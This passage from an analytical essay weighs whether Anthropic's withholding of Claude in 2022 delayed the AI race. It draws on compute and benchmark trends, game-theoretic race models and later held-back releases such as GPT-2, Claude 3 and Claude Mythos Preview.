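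Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, which makes it possible to test the effect of losing access. *Boardwalk Empire* (2024) estimates that the ban cost the Italian stock market 1.3% of its value within three days, compared with similar European companies, and 1.8% within five. Losing one chatbot seems unlikely to have done so much damage. Part of the fall may reflect the banking scare in Europe that month, because banks make up a large part of the Italian market.

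### Computing power

If ChatGPT had quickly sped up the capability race, developers should have trained larger models sooner than the earlier trend implied. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* tests this up to May 2024 using training compute, the total number of calculations that go into training a model.

In early 2022, before ChatGPT, Epoch found that the compute used to train notable models was growing about fourfold a year. Using three times as much data, it later estimated annual growth of 4.1-fold from 2010 to May 2024 and 4.4-fold from February 2022 onwards. These figures look like an unbroken trend, but the second is too imprecise to rule out a considerable speed-up, with a 90% interval from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold.

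The largest individual models give a sharper test. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, released in May 2020. If training compute had then grown four to five times a year, the largest model would have used 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ operations by March 2023 and 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ by December 2023. Epoch estimates 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, released that March, and 5 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini Ultra, released that December. Gemini Ultra was about as large as the old trend implied, even though Google had declared its code red a year earlier. Epoch looked for an acceleration at Google and found no decisive evidence of one.

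The computing power used to train leading models kept growing about fourfold a year after Epoch's study ended. Epoch estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is about 24 times as many as for GPT-4, which was released 28 months earlier.

When Epoch allowed the trend for language models to jump once, the best-fitting date was November 2022, the month ChatGPT launched. But that date is badly misleading on its own. Its 90% interval runs from January 2018 to November 2023, and the fit implies growth of 71-fold a year afterwards, which shows how few models it is based on. A trend with no jump also did better on a measure that penalises complexity.

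An unbroken trend doesn't prove that ChatGPT had no effect, because the trend becomes more expensive to sustain every year. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimate that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate it rises almost fourteenfold in three years. Without the money that followed ChatGPT, developers might have had to slow down. If so, capabilities advanced faster than they would have without the launch, even though the trend didn't change. Extending the old trend can't reveal such an effect, since it assumes that funding would have kept up with costs anyway.

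### Test scores

The highest score on Epoch's Capabilities Index hardly rose in the year when companies were rushing to release chatbots. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the next model to beat it, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.6 almost a year later. Other developers spent that time catching up with OpenAI.

Progress then sped up. Epoch fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the pace rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024. Epoch's 90% interval for that date runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so it excludes ChatGPT's launch by only about three and a half months.

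*General capability*, an essay on how people measure AI progress, compares the index to IQ, where the value of a point depends on modelling assumptions. A change from 8 to 15 points a year therefore doesn't strictly mean that AI was improving nearly twice as fast. Other measures give the finding some support. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds a speed-up on three of four measures, including METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in human working time. The exception was a set of programming problems that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

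In the same report, reasoning models explain the faster progress better than ChatGPT does. These models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, first came out in September 2024. Developers train them with much more reinforcement learning and let them use more computing power on each answer. On the three measures where progress sped up, separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted later results best. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI calculates that reasoning models improve by 14 points a year and other models by 6.

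The bend in April 2024 comes five months before the first of these models, which seems to count against this explanation, but Epoch's earlier method may have dated the bend too early. It forced the two lines to meet, so if scores really jumped in September, it would tend to put the bend before the jump. The gains are also concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. General growth in investment wouldn't obviously favour those two fields.

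ChatGPT could still have contributed through investment. Sixteen months is about long enough for money raised after a successful launch to produce better models. Reasoning models need a lot of computing power, and OpenAI may have had more of it for experiments because ChatGPT brought in revenue and investors. Estimates of training compute would miss much of this, since they cover finished models but not failed experiments. But researchers might have found the same methods on a smaller budget. Internal records of when OpenAI began work on reasoning, and how many chips it assigned to that work before and after November 2022, would help decide between these possibilities.

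The connection to 2022 weakens each year. Globaia, summarising a November 2026 assessment by METR, reports an estimate that progress at Anthropic has about doubled as AI speeds up the company's own research. That would be another cause of rapid progress, and one that has little to do with which chatbot came out first.

### How much one launch can explain

ChatGPT probably explains most of the timing of the product race in the first half of 2023, though less so for Microsoft, which had its own plans. It is reasonable to credit ChatGPT and GPT-4 together with most of the shift in private investment towards generative AI in 2023. The surge in capital spending from 2024 owes more to later developments, including stronger models, growing revenue and the companies' fear of one another. No measurable part of the change in capabilities is due to ChatGPT alone.

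Where the figures clearly change after ChatGPT's launch, the change shows that a successful chatbot had these effects, but not that they depended on OpenAI launching one in November. If Microsoft's new Bing had been the first success, some two to seven months later, much of the same money would probably have followed. A delay that short would barely change yearly investment totals, and the compute estimates are far too imprecise to reveal it. The figures are therefore consistent with either a delay of a few months or no delay.

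## What race models say about one company holding back

A model of the race shows which facts the length of the delay depends on, but can't establish that length by itself. In the simplest model, withholding Claude delayed the race by about four months if a launch in August 2022 would certainly have started it, and by about two months if the launch had a 50% chance of doing so. In the published models, restraint usually works better when rivals know about it and believe it.

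### A race that starts with the first release

Suppose the race starts when any company first releases a capable chat assistant. Holding back then delays the start only if the company would have released first, and only until the next company's release. This is only an illustration, and two of its dates are assumptions.

If Claude could have launched on 1 August 2022, and OpenAI would otherwise have launched its first assistant with GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, withholding Claude could have delayed the race by up to 225 days. ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 shortened that delay by 104 days, to 121. If Claude could have launched on 1 April 2022, the possible delay was 347 days and the actual delay was 243.

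Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed Claude's release by "roughly six months", partly because it was unsure of the model's safety and partly to avoid starting a race. Claude was released in March 2023, so he seems to mean that it could have launched in mid-September 2022. That would reduce the gain to about 77 days.

Whether the lost 104 days count against Anthropic depends on what withholding Claude is compared with. Compared with launching Claude in August, withholding it still delayed the start of the race by 121 days. But if the rumour about Claude made OpenAI hurry, the race began 104 days earlier than it would have if Anthropic had never built Claude.

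OpenAI wasn't the only rival. If Microsoft would have opened its Bing preview on 7 February 2023 even without ChatGPT, the possible delay, counted from August, falls from 225 days to 190. More rivals generally mean a shorter wait. If each rival is equally likely to launch on any day of the following year, independently of the others, the first launch comes after an average of six months with one rival, four months with two and three months with three.

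All this assumes that Claude would have started a race, but a restricted launch might have gone almost unnoticed. The simple columns in the table below multiply the days gained by the chance that Claude would have started a race, and assume that OpenAI would still have released ChatGPT on 30 November after a quiet Claude launch. The other columns assume that a quiet launch would have reassured OpenAI, which would then have waited until March. In that case, withholding Claude brought the race forward by 104 days.

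| Chance that Claude would have started a race | Launch possible 1 August, simple | 1 August, if a quiet launch reassured OpenAI | Launch possible 1 April, simple | 1 April, if a quiet launch reassured OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 121 days | 121 days | 243 days | 243 days |
| 75% | 91 | 65 | 182 | 156 |
| 50% | 61 | 9 | 122 | 70 |
| 25% | 30 | −48 | 61 | −17 |

Under the less favourable assumption, withholding Claude from August delayed the race on average only if the chance was above 46%, or above 30% for withholding it from April. This assumption is probably too harsh, because OpenAI's engineers could have tried Claude if it had been on sale, and might have found it more alarming than a rumour. But the assumption isn't absurd, since Character's chatbots were open to everyone and didn't seem to alarm anybody.

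Even odds are a reasonable guess, given how few users Anthropic could have served. If Claude could have launched in August, even odds imply an expected delay of about two months under the simple assumption and almost none under the harsher one.

### From a later race to later capabilities

A delay in the product race matters less if companies were already improving their models before it began. Suppose capability grows at a steady rate r₀ until the race starts on date s, and at rate r₁ afterwards. It reaches a given level L on the date T for which

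r₀s + r₁(T − s) = L.

Solving for T gives

T = L/r₁ + s(1 − r₀/r₁).

If the race starts later by a time d, capability therefore reaches level L later by d(1 − r₀/r₁).

For a four-month delay in the start, the results are:

- no delay in capability if the race doesn't speed up progress (r₁ = r₀)
- 1.9 months if progress becomes 1.9 times as fast
- 2.7 months if it becomes three times as fast.

The delay in capability can't exceed the delay in the start of the race, however fast the race is. The speed-up in the middle case is close to the one Epoch AI measured from 2024 onwards. But if that speed-up came from reasoning models that researchers would have developed on the same date anyway, the first case applies and withholding Claude didn't delay capabilities.

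The expected delay in capability is about 29 days, assuming even odds that Claude would have started a race, a gain of 121 days and the middle rate. The formula leaves out any overhang, which would shorten the delay.

### When knowing more about rivals raises the risk

Companies in a race may also take fewer precautions. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this for teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of precautions is also the probability that its AI works safely rather than causing a disaster.

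A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, and at e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

The table gives the model's results for full enmity and μ = 2. At this value of μ, the range of skill is twice the advantage a team gets from dropping all precautions.

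| What the teams know | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Two teams that know nothing about either team's capability take full precautions. Dropping some would improve a team's chance of winning only slightly, and would add danger in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. When both capabilities are public, the weaker team can see how many precautions it would have to drop to overtake the stronger one. The stronger team then drops some of its own to protect its lead, and it drops more when the lead is smaller. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little.

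This result concerns what rivals know about each other's strength. Knowing about each other's restraint can have the opposite effect, so the result doesn't by itself support Anthropic's secrecy in 2022. Armstrong and colleagues don't examine a team that restrains itself, but their assumptions are enough to work out a simple case.

If neither of two teams knows its own or the other's capability, with full enmity and μ = 1, both choose precautions of 0.5 in equilibrium, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If one team secretly takes full precautions, its rival stays at 0.5 and wins seven times out of eight, so the risk falls only to 44%. If the rival knows about the restraint and believes it, the rival raises its own precautions to about 0.82, because it is already likely to win and now has more to lose from a disaster. The risk then falls to 12%.

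Secret restraint also halves the cautious team's expected payoff, from 0.25 to 0.125, while restraint that the rival believes in raises it to 0.33. But once the rival has relaxed, the cautious team would gain by quietly reducing its precautions to about 0.7, so the rival has reason to doubt a promise of restraint that nobody can check.

The percentages don't measure the actual danger in 2022, because ChatGPT's launch didn't end the race with a single winner and Anthropic was deciding whether to release a model, not how carefully to build one. The general point about information still applies, because OpenAI could learn something about Anthropic's strength from a rumour that it had a chatbot, but nothing about its restraint.

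### Launching before a rival does

OpenAI had to decide when to launch, and economists have studied such decisions since the 1980s. In *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981), each firm has to weigh the profits it would gain at its rival's expense by adopting an innovation first against the money it might save by adopting later.

Fudenberg and Tirole studied what happens when firms can respond to each other in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985). Suppose two companies would both prefer to launch in March, but the first to launch earns more. If one plans to launch in March, the other does better by launching in February, and the first then prefers January. In this process, called pre-emption, the planned date keeps getting earlier until launching any sooner would cost so much that going first is worth no more than going second. Fudenberg and Tirole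 also found that if the gain from going first is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt late together without any agreement.

Both results fit part of what happened in 2022. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all held their chatbots back for months, and then a rumour apparently led OpenAI to rush its launch.

A simple rule shows how a rumour could have this effect. Suppose a company gains G by launching first instead of second, loses c for each month it launches too early, and thinks a rival will otherwise launch first with probability p. It should launch k months early if pG is greater than kc. OpenAI launched 104 days, or about 3.4 months, before the reported March plan. If going first was worth ten times the monthly loss, the early launch made sense if OpenAI put the chance of a rival otherwise launching first above 34%. If going first was worth twenty times the monthly loss, the chance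 only had to be above 17%.

OpenAI had modest expectations, which kept G low, but it also had little to lose, which kept c low. The rule depends on the ratio between G and c. A promise from Anthropic to wait, if OpenAI believed it, would have lowered p directly.

A launch can also discourage rivals. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under some conditions a firm with even a tiny head start can pre-empt its rivals. The outcome depends on whether a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader, because it may give up if it can't. OpenAI had GPT-4 almost ready in the summer of 2022 and could very likely have leapfrogged Claude, so a Claude launch would probably not have made it give up on chatbots.

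### Pausing when a disaster would hurt everyone

Several models from 2026 add a disaster that would ruin all the companies, which gives each of them a selfish reason to hold back. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their technology until they decide to stop for good. Advancing raises a firm's profits, but also the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, each firm keeps advancing regardless of what its rival does, but when the risk is high, each prefers to stop if the other does too.

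In this model, if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology. At that level, a firm knows that its rival will see it stop and will then want to stop too. If that news travels slowly enough, both may keep racing forever, which makes a disaster certain. If the rival never finds out that a firm has stopped, stopping is always worse for that firm than racing on, because its own technology stands still while the rival's advances and the danger remains.

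Fudenberg and Koh also model the case where each firm suspects that its rival will never stop. When the firms trust each other little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop immediately or race forever, and somewhat faster news about the rival can make things worse because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same economists, models firms that can pause and start again. The risk of disaster begins when the leading firm's technology passes a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. In the cooperative equilibrium, the firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader goes as far beyond the threshold as suits it, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. A leader may therefore pause alone, out of self-interest and without any promise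 from its rival. When the danger is low, however, the only equilibrium is a race.

These results don't explain Anthropic's restraint in 2022 very well. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that the systems then available were not an imminent concern, and in both models companies race when risk is low. The company feared what a race would lead to years later. It also continued its research, whereas in these models a firm that pauses stops improving its technology.

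*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one company's pause might achieve. The model covers a future period when AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If a common rule binds all three to the pace that is best for them jointly, the period lasts 69 months and the probability falls to 6%. If only one company slows to that pace, its rivals slow part of the way and the reduction in risk is much smaller. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, so the comparison between these cases is more useful than the percentages.

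Rivals may also speed up when one company slows slightly. Their chances of winning rise, which gives each of them more to lose in a disaster, but with several companies still competing, it also makes extra speed more rewarding. In Gan's model, rivals slow down if the prize for winning is more than N(N − 2) times what each company would keep anyway, where N is the number of companies. This is always true with two companies. With three, the prize must be more than three times what each would keep, and with four, more than eight times. One company's restraint is therefore more likely to spread when it has only one serious rival.

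A clear leader can achieve more alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, models two countries in which the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from what the leader has already discovered. If the leader halts, it stays ahead for 12 months, because the follower has less and less left to copy. In this model, a 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, compared with 27% for a joint pause of the same length. This assumes that the danger ends everywhere once either country completes the transition. A joint pause can last longer, while a leader that pauses alone for more than a year loses its lead.

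Anthropic had no such lead over OpenAI in 2022. It was closer to being one of several roughly equal companies, and a company in that position can achieve much less by holding back alone.

### Amodei's prisoner's dilemma

According to Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei compared his decision on Claude to the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both stay silent. Amodei said he wanted to change the industry so that the dilemma disappeared.

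The companies' behaviour in 2022 doesn't fit the prisoner's dilemma well, because in that game a company that cares only about its own payoff releases its model whatever its rivals do. Anthropic withheld Claude while other companies were holding back, and released it after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. OpenAI held back its chatbot until it heard about a rival's, and Google refused to release LaMDA until ChatGPT appeared. Their behaviour is closer to an assurance game, in which each player prefers to hold back if the others do, and restraint fails because the players don't trust one another. Amodei described such a preference in January 2026. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined it, and that Amodei agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

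However, some of the restraint in 2022 came from self-interest rather than cooperation. OpenAI's testers had been lukewarm about its chatbot, and Google had advertising revenue to protect. These companies held back because they didn't yet think a release would benefit them, and they may never have considered the common good.

The payoffs are also harder to rank than Amodei's comparison implies. Perrigo writes that withholding Claude probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, so holding back alone was expensive, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But Anthropic could reverse its decision, which a prisoner who stays silent can't do. It released Claude 104 days after ChatGPT and went on to build a very valuable business. The race has probably made both companies richer than joint restraint would have, so they face a prisoner's dilemma only if they also count the danger.

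Much of that danger falls on other people. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, compared competition on safety with a price war. Companies in a price war might all prefer to stop, but their customers benefit from it. A race that cuts safety below what the companies themselves would like can harm the public as well as the companies. All three worked at OpenAI at the time.

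Askell and colleagues listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely: trust between the companies, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a company that cooperates alone, small gains for one that exploits the others' cooperation, and large shared losses if nobody cooperates. OpenAI and Anthropic trusted each other little in 2022, and neither knew how much it could gain by launching first. The shared losses were potentially enormous but years away, so they had little influence on a launch decision that autumn.

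They also doubted that going first is always an advantage. A company that enters later can learn from the first one's research and mistakes, and some studies find that this often outweighs the benefits of being first. AI development might also be a race without a finish, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead. Anthropic's later success fits both points. If its managers had expected this in 2022, they would have seen less to lose by waiting.

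Some newer work does not assume a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing, and allows the costs of the race to exceed the benefits of winning it. If they do, a state may pause out of self-interest even when its rival keeps racing. By contrast, Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma between two countries and asks what inspections would keep both of them in a joint pause. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of catching a secret advance while the other country can still respond is enough to deter it. An agreement to pause may therefore not need perfect monitoring, though the payoffs in the example were chosen for illustration.

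### Secret, rumoured and promised restraint

The models make different predictions depending on whether the company that holds back is ahead and on what its rivals know.

| Model | A leader holds back | A follower holds back | Secret | Its model is rumoured | Publicly promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest release | Race waits for the next company | No effect | Rivals keep their own dates | A shorter delay if a rival hurries | Rivals keep their own dates if they believe it |
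| Winner takes all | Safer if its lead is large | The leader can afford more precautions if it knows | Small benefit | More danger if it shows that the rivals are close | Large benefit if believed |
| Pre-emption | A rival may launch first | Little effect unless rivals fear its launch | Rivals act on their guesses | Rivals launch sooner | Rivals have less reason to hurry |
| Shared disaster | It can pause while its lead lasts | It usually does better by catching up | Costly to the company, and rivals continue | Rivals learn of its progress, not its pause | Can work if trust is high or others can check |

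In 2022 Anthropic held back in secret while its AI model was rumoured to exist, which combined two of the less favourable cases. Complete secrecy would have been better in the earliest-release race model, and a believable promise to hold back would have been better in the others.

A promise from Anthropic could still have failed. In Gan's model, when a race has several rivals and a modest prize, the others speed up if one company slows slightly. Even if OpenAI had believed the promise, it could have launched early for fear of Google or Microsoft, which Anthropic didn't control.

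## How other decisions to hold back a model turned out, 2019 to 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and said the same day that it would not release the full version. Anthropic, by contrast, said nothing publicly about Claude in 2022. Since then Anthropic has held back or slowed several other models, mostly in public, and rivals usually caught up within months. Developers could decide for themselves when to stop holding back if the reason was a problem they could fix, such as a missing safeguard, but when they were worried about what rivals might do, they held back only until those rivals acted.

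### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a piece of writing plausibly for several paragraphs. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a paper describing it but released only a version less than a tenth of the size. In its announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, OpenAI said people might use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online or automate spam. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile Tech Trenches essay on AI companies' warnings, points out that Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2.

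OpenAI then released the model in stages. A version with 345 million parameters came out in May and one with 774 million on 20 August. The full model followed on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. Between stages, OpenAI and several universities studied how convincing people found the text and how well software could detect it.

OpenAI did not expect to stop others from building the same model. It acknowledged in its announcement that some researchers could reproduce the results, but argued that a delay would give people time to discuss the consequences. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said in June that he had trained a copy and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, partly because he thought that ignoring the first attempt at caution would make later attempts harder. Two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya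 Cohen, did release their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy on 22 August, 189 days after OpenAI's announcement. They estimated that the computing would cost about $50,000.

After the copy came out, OpenAI waited another 75 days before releasing the full model. It acknowledged then that others had published larger models since August. It said that it had kept to its plan in order to provide a test case of a staged release, and that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That finding is hard to interpret, because GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, or the people who would have misused it may not have had enough time with a strong version.

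OpenAI had published GPT-2's design, so two people with modest funds were able to copy the model in 189 days. By mid-2022 far fewer groups could have afforded to copy a leading model, because training costs had risen about twentyfold in three and a half years at the growth rate that Cottier and colleagues estimated. But the groups that could still afford it were the ones that mattered for a race, and OpenAI already had a model similar to Claude, so it didn't need 189 days to copy it.

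The refusal also made GPT-2 famous. Newspapers that would have ignored a paper on language modelling described it as an AI too dangerous to release. A company that mainly fears drawing attention to a technology therefore has a reason to hold it back quietly, as Anthropic did with Claude in 2022.

### Claude 3 and a promise nobody published

When Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March 2024, the largest version was by some measures the best model available to the public. Some people in AI safety believed that Anthropic had promised to stay close to the frontier without pushing it forward, and they thought the release broke that promise.

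Part of the evidence for such a promise comes from private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Anthropic's first investors, was among those who said they had understood from Amodei that the company would not launch a model that meaningfully advanced the frontier. Anthropic also wrote in a March 2023 post that a release had become acceptable because the gap between Claude and public models was narrowing, which a reader could easily take as a rule for later models too.

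However, a pitch from the same period gave investors little reason to think that Anthropic intended to follow other companies. In the pitch, which TechCrunch reported on in April 2023, Anthropic said it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the strongest AI of the day. It argued that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

Anthropic's defenders, including some of its staff, replied that it had never publicly made such a commitment. That seems to be right, since the March 2023 post describes a policy of caution without promising to continue it. The advance was also small, with Claude 3 Opus beating the year-old GPT-4 by less than one point on Epoch AI's index. If Anthropic had promised not to "meaningfully" advance the frontier, it arguably kept that promise.

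But people who joined or funded Anthropic because of what they heard in private can reasonably feel misled, even if nothing was in writing. Whatever Amodei said privately, it couldn't help slow a race, because OpenAI and Google couldn't rely on a promise they had never received, and nobody could hold Anthropic to wording that existed only in people's memories.

OpenAI released GPT-4o, its next flagship model, 70 days after Claude 3. OpenAI must have been training the model well before Claude 3 came out in March, so Claude 3 could at most have affected the release date. The 70-day gap is still a useful measure of how briefly a small lead lasted.

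In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now accepts that although his "race to the top" works better for the company in front, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Zvi responds to this footnote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that if Anthropic can set an example from second place, it has less excuse for racing to be first.

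Amodei could reply that a company well behind doesn't attract the researchers or customers whose choices put pressure on rivals. He had told critics a month earlier that the strategy works only at the frontier. But a company can be at the frontier without advancing it, which is what Claude 3's critics had wanted Anthropic to do.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels by the harm they could do and set out the protections each level required. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous faster than it could build those protections. The promise didn't depend on rivals agreeing to do the same.

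Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg, describes how the levels applied to biological weapons. A model at level 2 might give instructions, but they would be unreliable and no more detailed than those found through a web search. A model at level 3 could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use such a weapon. Before releasing a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect its code better and block dangerous answers. If it couldn't do so immediately, it had to weaken the model or postpone the release.

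The policy had a small test in February 2025, when members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people create biological weapons. Competitors were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision "painful", according to Infobae.

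Anthropic delayed the model by a week, which is too short to affect a race. It did so because its rule required an answer to a specific question, and the delay ended when testers answered it, without any rival having to act. The public learned of the delay some months later, when the news could only reflect well on Anthropic.

The promise to pause was never absolute. From October 2024, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protections, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. In February 2026, version 3 of the policy dropped the commitment to pause whenever safeguards fell short. It replaced that commitment with published safety goals, regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, and a much narrower promise to delay development if the risk of catastrophe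 was serious and Anthropic had a significant lead.

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". His argument has merit because, if several companies are about to build equally dangerous models, one company's pause removes only a small part of the danger, as in Gan's model of three racing companies. In that case, the pause also gives more influence to companies that may care less about safety.

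But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. Companies make promises like this to bind themselves when keeping them becomes difficult, and a promise that lapses when rivals advance gives those rivals little reason to slow down. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the new condition applies. Because the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart, it could nearly always conclude that its lead wasn't significant enough.

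The change brought Anthropic's written policy closer to Amodei's latest account of 2022, since its general rule for pausing now depended on rivals too.

### Claude Mythos Preview

According to Amodei, Anthropic first had models in a new, more powerful class called Mythos that same February. It then held them back longer than it had held back any model under the old promise.

An accidental leak in late March revealed that Anthropic had an unreleased model, larger than its Opus models, which it considered a step change in computer hacking, according to Zvi's *AI #162*. Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April and said it was too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. The company instead gave access to about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair their systems first.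 Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* lists the partners and adds that the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve reportedly warned large banks about the model.

Anthropic's stated reason was therefore misuse, as OpenAI's had been with GPT-2, and Anthropic didn't mention fear of a race. To reduce that risk, partners could fix vulnerabilities while Anthropic built filters to stop customers from using the model for attacks. On 9 June, 63 days after the April announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which *AI #172: The First Fable* describes as a Mythos-class model with strong safeguards.

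#### Safeguards or a shortage of chips

Some outsiders suspected that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to supply Mythos to everybody, and in April Big Technology asked whether the talk of danger was a cover story for the shortage. The suspicion was reasonable, because larger models usually need more computing power for every answer and Anthropic was looking for capacity at the time. Zvi's *AI #165* lists a deal for another five gigawatts from Amazon among that week's news, and a week earlier he had mentioned a large order of Google's chips that wouldn't come into service until 2027.

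Amodei has denied that computing capacity was the real reason. In his October post he linked the June release to stronger protections against cyberattacks. The dates partly support him, because Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale in June, long before the Google chips were due. Zvi notes in *AI #164* that OpenAI also limited access to a cybersecurity model that April, which he considered less capable than Mythos. So restricting a model over cybersecurity wasn't unique to a company with one very large model and too few chips.

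Anthropic may still have been short of chips in April. It may have found more capacity by June, or reduced the computing power the model needed, and the two months it spent on safeguards would have given it time to do so. Its records of how many chips it could have assigned to Mythos in April would show whether there was a shortage. The safeguards were probably necessary for a general release, and a shortage may have made waiting for them easier.

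#### How soon others caught up

The size of Anthropic's lead is disputed. The technology writer Ramez Naam put Mythos on the same scale as other companies' models and found that Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether that comparison meant anything. Zvi, who describes the exchange in *Claude Mythos #3*, thought it did, but preferred to compare Mythos with earlier Claude models. Mythos exceeded those models by more than their trend implied.

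OpenAI was close behind. In the week after the Mythos announcement, it was preparing a large new model code-named Spud, and by mid-April it had released GPT-5.4-Cyber to selected users. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, took longer to catch up in Mythos's most sensitive field, exploiting software flaws. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic said Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos in this field. That was about eight months after Anthropic says it first had such models and six months after the announcement.

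OpenAI reportedly rushed to launch ChatGPT in November 2022 after hearing a rumour about Claude. It reacted differently to Mythos in April. It learned of the rival model and the decision to restrict it at nearly the same time, and it restricted its own cybersecurity model in a similar way. This is the best example in the series of a company holding back and a rival doing the same.

Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit for OpenAI's caution. According to Big Technology, OpenAI had already hinted that it would offer a cybersecurity product only to a small group. It had its own reasons to be careful, since any company would hesitate to sell a hacking tool to everyone while banks and governments were alarmed. A restricted release can also be good advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to sell suggests that it is the most powerful one available. Spud was meanwhile on its way, so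 Anthropic's caution with one product didn't obviously slow the development of the next.

According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day of the announcement, despite the restriction. A limited release keeps a model from most people, but it gives the developer many more places to guard than keeping the model in-house.

#### The lead that Amodei says he gave up

On 21 October 2026 Amodei defended his record in a post on X, replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin had criticised Anthropic's response to a row over its leaked draft of an AI safety bill. Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. One was the delay to Mythos. Constantin quotes him as writing that "we likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

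The restriction on Mythos delayed its general sale by at most four months, from February to June. Developers always need some time to prepare a model for sale. OpenAI took about seven months with GPT-4, from August 2022 to March 2023, so Anthropic would probably have spent some of the time between February and April on ordinary testing, whatever the model could do. If Anthropic could otherwise have put Mythos on general sale on 7 April, the restriction delayed the sale by about two months. The estimated delay for the Claude of 2022 also depends on the starting date chosen.

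Delaying a release as Anthropic did with Mythos slows the product race but does little to slow the capability race. While only 50 partners had Mythos, competitors couldn't copy it, and Anthropic's researchers could continue to improve it. Anthropic mainly lost two to four months of sales at a time when no competitor would have had a comparable model to sell.

### The training delay of November 2026

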